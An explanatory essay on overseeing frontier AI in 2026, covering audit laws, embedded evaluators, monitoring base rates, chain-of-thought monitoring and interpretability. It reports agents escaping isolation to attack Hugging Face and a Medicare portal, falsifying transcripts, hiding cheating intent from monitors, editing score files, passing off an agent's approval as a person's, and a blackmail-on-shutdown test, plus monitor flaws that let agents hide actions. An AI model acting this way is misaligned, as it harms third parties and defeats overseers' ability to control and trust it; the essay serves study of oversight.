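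In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city enforced the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls about these tools didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

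The law failed mostly because employers decided whether they needed an audit, and because the city waited for complaints from candidates, who rarely know that software has rejected them. The impact ratio may also be a narrow measure, but that was a smaller problem. An audit law for AI developers would be easier to put into effect, since there are few frontier developers and they are well known.

### What the law requires in late 2026

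Lawmakers have found it easier to require disclosure than audits. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer can meet the second requirement by reporting little or no outside involvement. Illinois lawmakers have since taken up independent audits of frontier developers in SB 315.

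Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers allow more access to a company than most voluntary arrangements do, but the Commission doesn't have to use them on any particular model, and it needs staff who know what to ask for.

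Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI has since presented its work with outside assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because the accord is voluntary, each company can largely decide how much an outsider sees.

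### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually started work when a company had finished training a model and was about to release it. Embedded evaluators are supposed to see much more. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring them into his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable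 to an employee's, so they can watch models in training, follow release decisions and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Like OpenAI, it says that this work has no standards yet. The deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic plans to add other evaluators.

OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ a good deal:

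| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the staff who may talk to it |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | May not publish results on internal-only models |
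| Goodfire | Analyse the internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI will provide relevant code and data, records of training runs with the models' reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of the models to query, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It may withhold information that is technically infeasible or insecure to share, or that would expose its intellectual property.

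Under the publication terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI can request the redaction of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. If the logs show this, Apollo can report it. If they don't and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused and how the refusal limits its conclusions.

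Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that began in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and can read chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI may request redactions in the public report, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

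### The dispute over the terms

Critics are right that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

A narrow scope is fine if the conclusion is equally narrow. METR can learn a lot from one training run, and it sets its own priorities within that run. But as Zvi Mowshowitz points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic describes such checks as one of the main purposes of embedded evaluation. A reader who hears that four groups have assessed OpenAI could easily assume that one of them checked this.

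The approved lists of staff are a more serious limit. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's list approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That helps when an assessor knows whom to ask, but does little for an engineer with an unexpected concern. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected to the terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three may have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also have inside knowledge of how such visits work.

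The assessors' lack of access to internal chat matters for a similar reason. The Cheliabinsk tank fraud probably came to light because workers complained, and workers at a software company complain in internal chat. OpenAI has reasons for caution, since those messages also contain trade secrets and private remarks, and AI companies worry that evaluators might take what they learn to a rival. Invited assessors can't force a company to hand over internal messages, but a court can do so in a lawsuit like the one California's attorney general filed against OpenAI in November, over what he said were 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

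Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and, in many cases, on who investigates. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Transluce says that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Companies ordinarily vet visitors for these reasons, though OpenAI could also use a veto to keep out a critic.

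Auditors may also misreport what they find when the company they audit pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just inside the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to payment alone.

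The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day the arrangement was announced, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture may not meet the first condition, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 of its staff would train to use Claude.

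Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR also refuses payment but accepts free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still needs the company to invite it back. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence anyway, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

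In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about how much access the pilot gave evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The research group Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That report would at least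 be honest, and Apollo can make it because it has the right to explain its limits.

### What evaluators have found so far

None of the four November projects has produced a report, but two earlier visits to OpenAI have. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers investigated what the agents had done. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then extended the visit to six. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, hard to understand or missing key details. Access to more material would not have given the team more time to read it.

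The other visit was a trial of embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and another could have let coding agents get around security restrictions.

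This is good evidence for giving auditors deep access, because in three weeks two people found weaknesses that the company's own staff had apparently missed. Their task was also well defined, since a monitor is supposed to record certain actions and an auditor can show that it doesn't. Nobody has a comparable specification for a model that never deceives its users.

The public has to take most of the result on trust. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards. The evaluators haven't checked those fixes, whereas a financial auditor who found a broken control would normally test it again before relying on it.

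## Can AI systems be watched while they work?

An auditor can test a monitor for three weeks and leave, but the monitor has to keep working for the rest of the year. It also has far more to check than an auditor, because AI companies now run very large numbers of agents.

### How much there is to watch

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a set of cybersecurity tests that launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. A person reading one every 30 seconds would need about 73 eight-hour days, not counting the agents' transcripts. The three outside investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, and used about $400,000 worth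 of free access to AI models.

Those figures come from a single set of tests. Agents also do much of the companies' everyday work. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest uninterrupted sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

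Outsiders can't measure the total amount of automated AI research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on it depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

### Ten harmful records in a million

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 records a day, each describing one action, and 10 of the actions are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless records it flags, is 1%.

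On an average day, the monitor flags 9.9 harmful records and about 10,000 harmless ones (1% of 999,990), so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the checks take 834 hours a day, which would fill the working day of about 104 reviewers.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all records that are harmful. If b is the base rate, h the share of harmful records that the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate, then:

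share of alarms that are real = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

With b at 0.001% and f as in the example, 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false even if the monitor caught every harmful record. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more harmful records. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.001%, a thousandth of its value in the example.

The monitor is still worth having. If the same 104 people instead read 10,000 randomly chosen records each day, they would have only about a 10% chance of finding any harmful ones.

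A company can reduce the work by adding a second stage. A cheap monitor reads every record, and a slower, more expensive one reads only the roughly 1% that the first flags. Suppose the second monitor flags 95% of the harmful records it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Screening | Harmful records that reach a person | Harmless records that reach a person | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
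| One monitor | 9.9 | 10,000 | 104 |
| Two monitors, independent errors | 9.4 | 100 | About 1 |
| Two monitors, partly shared errors | 9.4 | 3,000 | 31 |

The second row assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the second monitor sees only records that the first has flagged, and two AI monitors may wrongly flag the same ones. In the third row, the second monitor passes on 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, so the company needs 31 reviewers instead of one. Neither arrangement catches harmful records that the first monitor misses.

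Treating every record as a separate event can make monitoring look harder than it is. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each had left one harmful record and the monitor had caught 10% of them, it would have raised 70 alarms about one set of tests. 700 harmless records would have raised about seven. A company that counted alarms by source would notice the difference, even though each alarm was weak evidence. Counting alarms doesn't help with harm that happens in one step, such as the altered line of code that copies the payroll firm's salary records to an outside server.

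### What human reviewers miss

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise a harmful record when they see one. People are bad at this when nearly everything they look at is harmless. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers missed 30% of the real alarms in the first row of the table, they would find about seven harmful records a day instead of ten.

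Airport security staff face the same problem, which airports partly address by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the scans. An AI company could plant harmful records in the same way, which would also let it measure how many its reviewers catch. A second monitor also helps. In the second row of the table, nearly 9% of the records that reach a person are harmful, so the reviewer sees a real one several times a day.

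Reviewers also rely on the machine that helps them instead of checking for themselves. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that announced important events. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

Training reduces people's tendency to follow incorrect automated suggestions but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct rating for 82% of scans when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, those figures were 80% and 20%. A reviewer is in much the same position when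 an AI monitor attaches a note to an alarm saying it is probably harmless.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to justify using faulty algorithms. He would require agencies to show evidence that their staff can oversee an algorithm before they use it.

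Users of coding agents often stop checking each step. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned to watch for signs of trouble instead of approving everything, which could be a better use of their attention. However, the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

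### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes several occasions when people or monitoring tools noticed that something was wrong:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
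- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, another alert led responders to discover that agents had compromised it. They took the service offline and made several changes. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, a monitoring tool raised an alert about further suspicious activity inside OpenAI.

By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly, on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, when its responders compared their findings with Hugging Face's evidence.

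On 27 June, the monitor correctly flagged dangerous activity. People looked at the activity, understood roughly where it came from and let it continue. A more sensitive monitor would only have sent the same people another alert. In Manheim and Homewood's product of coverage, detection and remediation, remediation was close to zero.

The mistake is easier to see now than it was in June. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, so the responders had reason to expect suspicious network activity. We also don't know how many similar alerts they had correctly dismissed. But the team that saw forbidden internet access in May had evidence that could have changed the decision in June. OpenAI says that even after the July outage, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face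 breach* (2026) sums up the report by saying that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

Agents can also falsify the logs that investigators rely on afterwards. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although every case it saw was on a small scale. At that rate, the other transcripts can still give a good picture of the attack, but a company that relied on a single agent's transcript to establish what that agent had done would have a serious problem.

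### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past restrictions on a statistics website run by Services Australia, which administers the country's Medicare health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

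Nobody noticed for about eight weeks that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare portal. According to OpenAI, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company found the activity in mid-August during a review of earlier training and tests prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. It took almost four more weeks to tell the Australian government because it wanted to finish its investigation first. It has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

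On 10 September OpenAI sent an email to a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. The agency read it on 11 September and informed the national cybersecurity authorities on 15 September. It didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI connected it to its agents | 20 July | Mid-August |
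| OpenAI told the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| Had that organisation noticed already? | Yes | No |

The Australian government's monitoring failed as well. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Hugging Face's engineers noticed an intruder in their production systems, but the Medicare portal mostly held public statistics, and an organisation has less reason to watch a site like that closely.

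The Medicare case also shows the value of keeping records. OpenAI missed the access when it happened but could still find it two months later, once it knew what kind of behaviour to look for. OpenAI says its investigation of the Hugging Face attack included reviews of millions of past runs. A late review can't prevent the original harm, but it can uncover other cases and give a company a better idea of how often such behaviour occurs.

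### California's allegations

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its own report, OpenAI instead says its response began with an internal alert on 19 July, but it acknowledges that it didn't connect the attack to its agents until after Hugging Face's disclosure.

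IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 or so losses of control in the complaint are cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

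The number 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs OpenAI searched and how many cases the search missed. If there were 80 cases in eight million runs, the rate would be 10 in a million, the same as in the example above.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is easy to collect because the model writes it anyway. Another model can read it in seconds, and it may reveal a plan before the agent acts. A log of actions often leaves their purpose unclear. For example, a payroll agent that opens the salary file may be fixing a bug or collecting data to send elsewhere, and its chain of thought may show which.

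In a 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, OpenAI researchers tested how well monitors catch cheating in programming tasks. A monitor that could read the chain of thought caught about 95% of the cheating they examined, while one that saw only the actions and final answers caught about 60%.

The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack suggest that the agents' reasoning would have been a useful signal there too. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. OpenAI says the monitor it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In July, however, its chain-of-thought monitoring focused on coding work inside the company and much less on research runs like the one in which the attack happened.

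OpenAI's claim is plausible, but it concerns an incident the company had already studied in detail. We would also need to know how many harmless runs would have set off the same alert. The company now aims to monitor every model connected to tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

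Under that rule, the responders in June would have had to stop the test unless they had a reason to let it continue. The rule is practical only if severe alerts are rare. If there were 100 a day and one in five were still unclear after half an hour, the company would have to pause something 20 times a day, and staff would be under pressure to dismiss more alerts as false.

Several dozen researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits described both the value of this signal and its weaknesses in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a model must write out some of its reasoning when a task takes too many steps to complete internally, much as a person needs paper for long division. A plan for serious harm may often be that difficult. But they call the opportunity fragile, for several reasons:

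- Training that rewards only results gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable, so the text may drift into shorthand that people can't follow.
- If developers also reward reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to leave out the bad parts and still act on them.
- Future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers, with no text to read.

The second of these is Goodhart's law again, and the 2025 paper on cheating found it in practice. When the researchers penalised a model for expressing an intention to cheat, it eventually stopped mentioning the intention but kept cheating. A developer who wants a model's stated intentions to remain informative therefore has to avoid training on them, even when the monitor finds something the developer would like to correct.

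A readable chain of thought may also be incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic gave models questions that came with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Monitoring may still work, by Korbak and colleagues' argument, because using a hint takes very little reasoning, while planning an attack takes a lot. Still, the result means that a harmless-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence of safety than an openly harmful one is of danger.

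The signal is probably getting weaker. AISI's researchers reported in December that many of the properties it depends on were eroding. According to the California complaint, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's own published research found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

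### Monitoring after release

Most customers who use AI agents have far fewer staff than the company that made the model, and much less access to it. The payroll firm may see its agent's commands but only a summary of its reasoning, or no reasoning at all. According to a summary in Issues in Science and Technology of a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), monitoring at this stage still lacks established best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary.

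NIST distinguishes six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Each needs different people and evidence. At the payroll firm, functionality monitoring might check that wages are correct, and security monitoring might look for unusual access to the salary file. Human factors monitoring might include checking whether the engineer still reads the changes before approving them. The firm could do well on functionality and security for months while the engineer gradually stopped reading the changes.

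Regulators are even further from being able to watch AI systems while they work. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that existing arrangements for intermittent oversight don't give regulators suitable tools to oversee agents or to intervene when necessary. The EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems once they are on the market and to report serious incidents, but a regulator who relies on those reports would learn of an attack lasting two and a half days too late to stop it.

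The distinction between testing and release also does not fit the incidents of 2026 well. The attack on Hugging Face and the entry into the Medicare portal both came from agents used in OpenAI's internal work. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it ran without several of the safeguards the company applies to its products. A law that required monitoring only after release would not have covered either incident.

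## Can an overseer look inside the system instead?

A system produces its logs and chains of thought, so they can mislead their readers. Interpretability researchers instead try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. If they could do this reliably, an overseer wouldn't have to wait for a bad action or trust the model's account of its work. What the overseer needs depends on why the system is hard to understand.

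### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reaches its decisions. Its owner may keep it secret. The people who want to understand it may not know how to read code. Or the computation may be too large, and too unlike human reasoning, for anyone to follow.

Disclosing a model's weights ends the secrecy, but an auditor still needs a method for making sense of them. Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1, so anyone can download the largest version and look at all 405 billion of them. An overseer who can't read code can hire an engineer who can. But the model uses each weight in about one multiplication for every word fragment it writes. An engineer who did one multiplication a second would need about 13,000 years to work through a single fragment, and still wouldn't know what the numbers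 meant.

### Pulling concepts apart

One obvious method is to find out what each artificial neuron responds to. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistaken assumption, and gives examples of the problems with this method. Some neurons in image classifiers seemed to respond to one feature, such as whiskers, but many others respond to several unrelated features.

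The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by representing each concept as a direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons. Imagine two neurons that store five concepts as arrows of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle. We can score how strongly a concept is present by how far the neurons' activity points along its arrow. If only concept 1 is present, its score is 1 and its two neighbours' scores are 0.31, so there is little confusion. If only the two neighbours are present, their arrows add up to one that points the same way as concept 1's. Concept 1's score is then 0.62 although it is absent, and the two neighbours' scores are only 0.19 each.

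The arrangement works only if few concepts occur at once. Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, which leaves room for far more directions that barely overlap.

A sparse autoencoder takes advantage of this. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activity x as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the directions, and nearly all the z's are zero. Researchers look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

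The label may be wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT. The sentences that most activated one neuron had a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used a different collection of sentences. Researchers therefore also test a label by removing or strengthening the feature while the model runs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the label. If removing the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" does not change what the model writes about the bridge, either the label is wrong or the model has another way to get the same information.

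### Looking for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that a developer had hidden in a model. They trained the model to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and conceal that it was doing so. As mentioned earlier, only the team limited to queries failed to find the objective.

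The result doesn't isolate the value of interpretability, because a team that has the weights can also retrain a copy of the model. The experiment also guaranteed that there was something to find, while an auditor of a commercial model has to decide when to stop looking without that guarantee.

A newer method found signs of the same objective without a long investigation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal patterns that correspond to words a model could say but hasn't said. Their Jacobian lens calculates how a tiny change in the activity of one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same point in the text and later. They average this over 1,000 prompts to remove effects that belong to one context:

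J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents a layer's activity. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's normal last step gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say. For example, when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

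They applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective just as it began to answer. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a version of the model without the objective. An older lens, which assumes every layer represents words the same way, found neither word.

But Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to count. The lists mostly contained ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who didn't know the secret would have had to notice that "bias" was out of place.

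### What the lens can and can't read

In the middle layers, about 25 of these word patterns were typically active at once. They explained at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity beyond what random patterns explained. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the readable part to thoughts a person can describe and use in planning, and the rest to the brain circuits that adjust posture. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

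Much of the unread 90% seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, which makes it less worrying. When the researchers suppressed the readable patterns, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. A complicated plan may therefore have to pass through the part that the lens can read, much as a difficult task may force a model to write out its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised bad behaviour might bypass that part. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one word fragment to express, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

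They also tested whether the patterns affect behaviour. In a fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fictional" and "simulation", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

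So the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, and someone who watched only the original runs would have overestimated how safe it was. In the other 167 altered runs, the model still didn't attempt blackmail, often because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong. All the runs came from six versions of one scenario, so the 7% figure is weak evidence of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere.

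An alarming word can appear without bad intent. The lens showed "fake" when Claude Opus 4.6 invented a software bug and was about to present it as a discovery. It also showed "fake" when Claude Opus 4.5 correctly recognised that somebody had planted false search results. A monitor that raised an alert at every "fake" would flag both models, even though the second was being careful.

A search can also miss a problem if it uses the wrong prompts. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then to misbehave more widely. As the model started to answer ordinary programming requests, the lens often showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". It showed nothing unusual on other subjects, so an auditor who tested only general conversation would have missed the problem.

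### Use in release decisions

Anthropic has applied the lens to transcripts from its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, including the one with the invented bug. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that recorded the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. In a third, the model got a subordinate AI agent to approve an action and then presented the approval as a person's. The lens showed "fraud" while the model wrote the message.

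In each of these cases, an auditor who read the whole transcript could find the misconduct without the lens. The internal evidence helps an auditor judge intent, such as whether the model misunderstood the task or knew the numbers were false, but it needs careful interpretation. In a fourth case, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one, but the lens had shown "hiding" before the wrong answer arrived. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the early "hiding" signal to the model's instructions, which described its use of tools as private.

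These examples show that interpretability is now part of the audits that inform release decisions, but not that its findings have ever stopped or delayed a release.

Developers can also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those patterns undid most of the improvement, so they had helped produce it. But if developers start to train models for good lens readings, those readings become a target, and Goodhart's law applies to internal measures too.

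### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone will find compact, step-by-step explanations of how large models work. Few psychologists explain a person's decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Like brains, large neural networks are complex, with countless weak interactions between their parts.

They also point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. If a description that short captured the model's behaviour, they argue, we probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved long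 ago.

A shorter description has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule works, and those situations are often the dangerous ones.

The field's record, at least until May 2025, supports them:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced whole layers of the model with random numbers.
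- In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons involved in one task in a model with 70 billion parameters. The neurons they found explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. They had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

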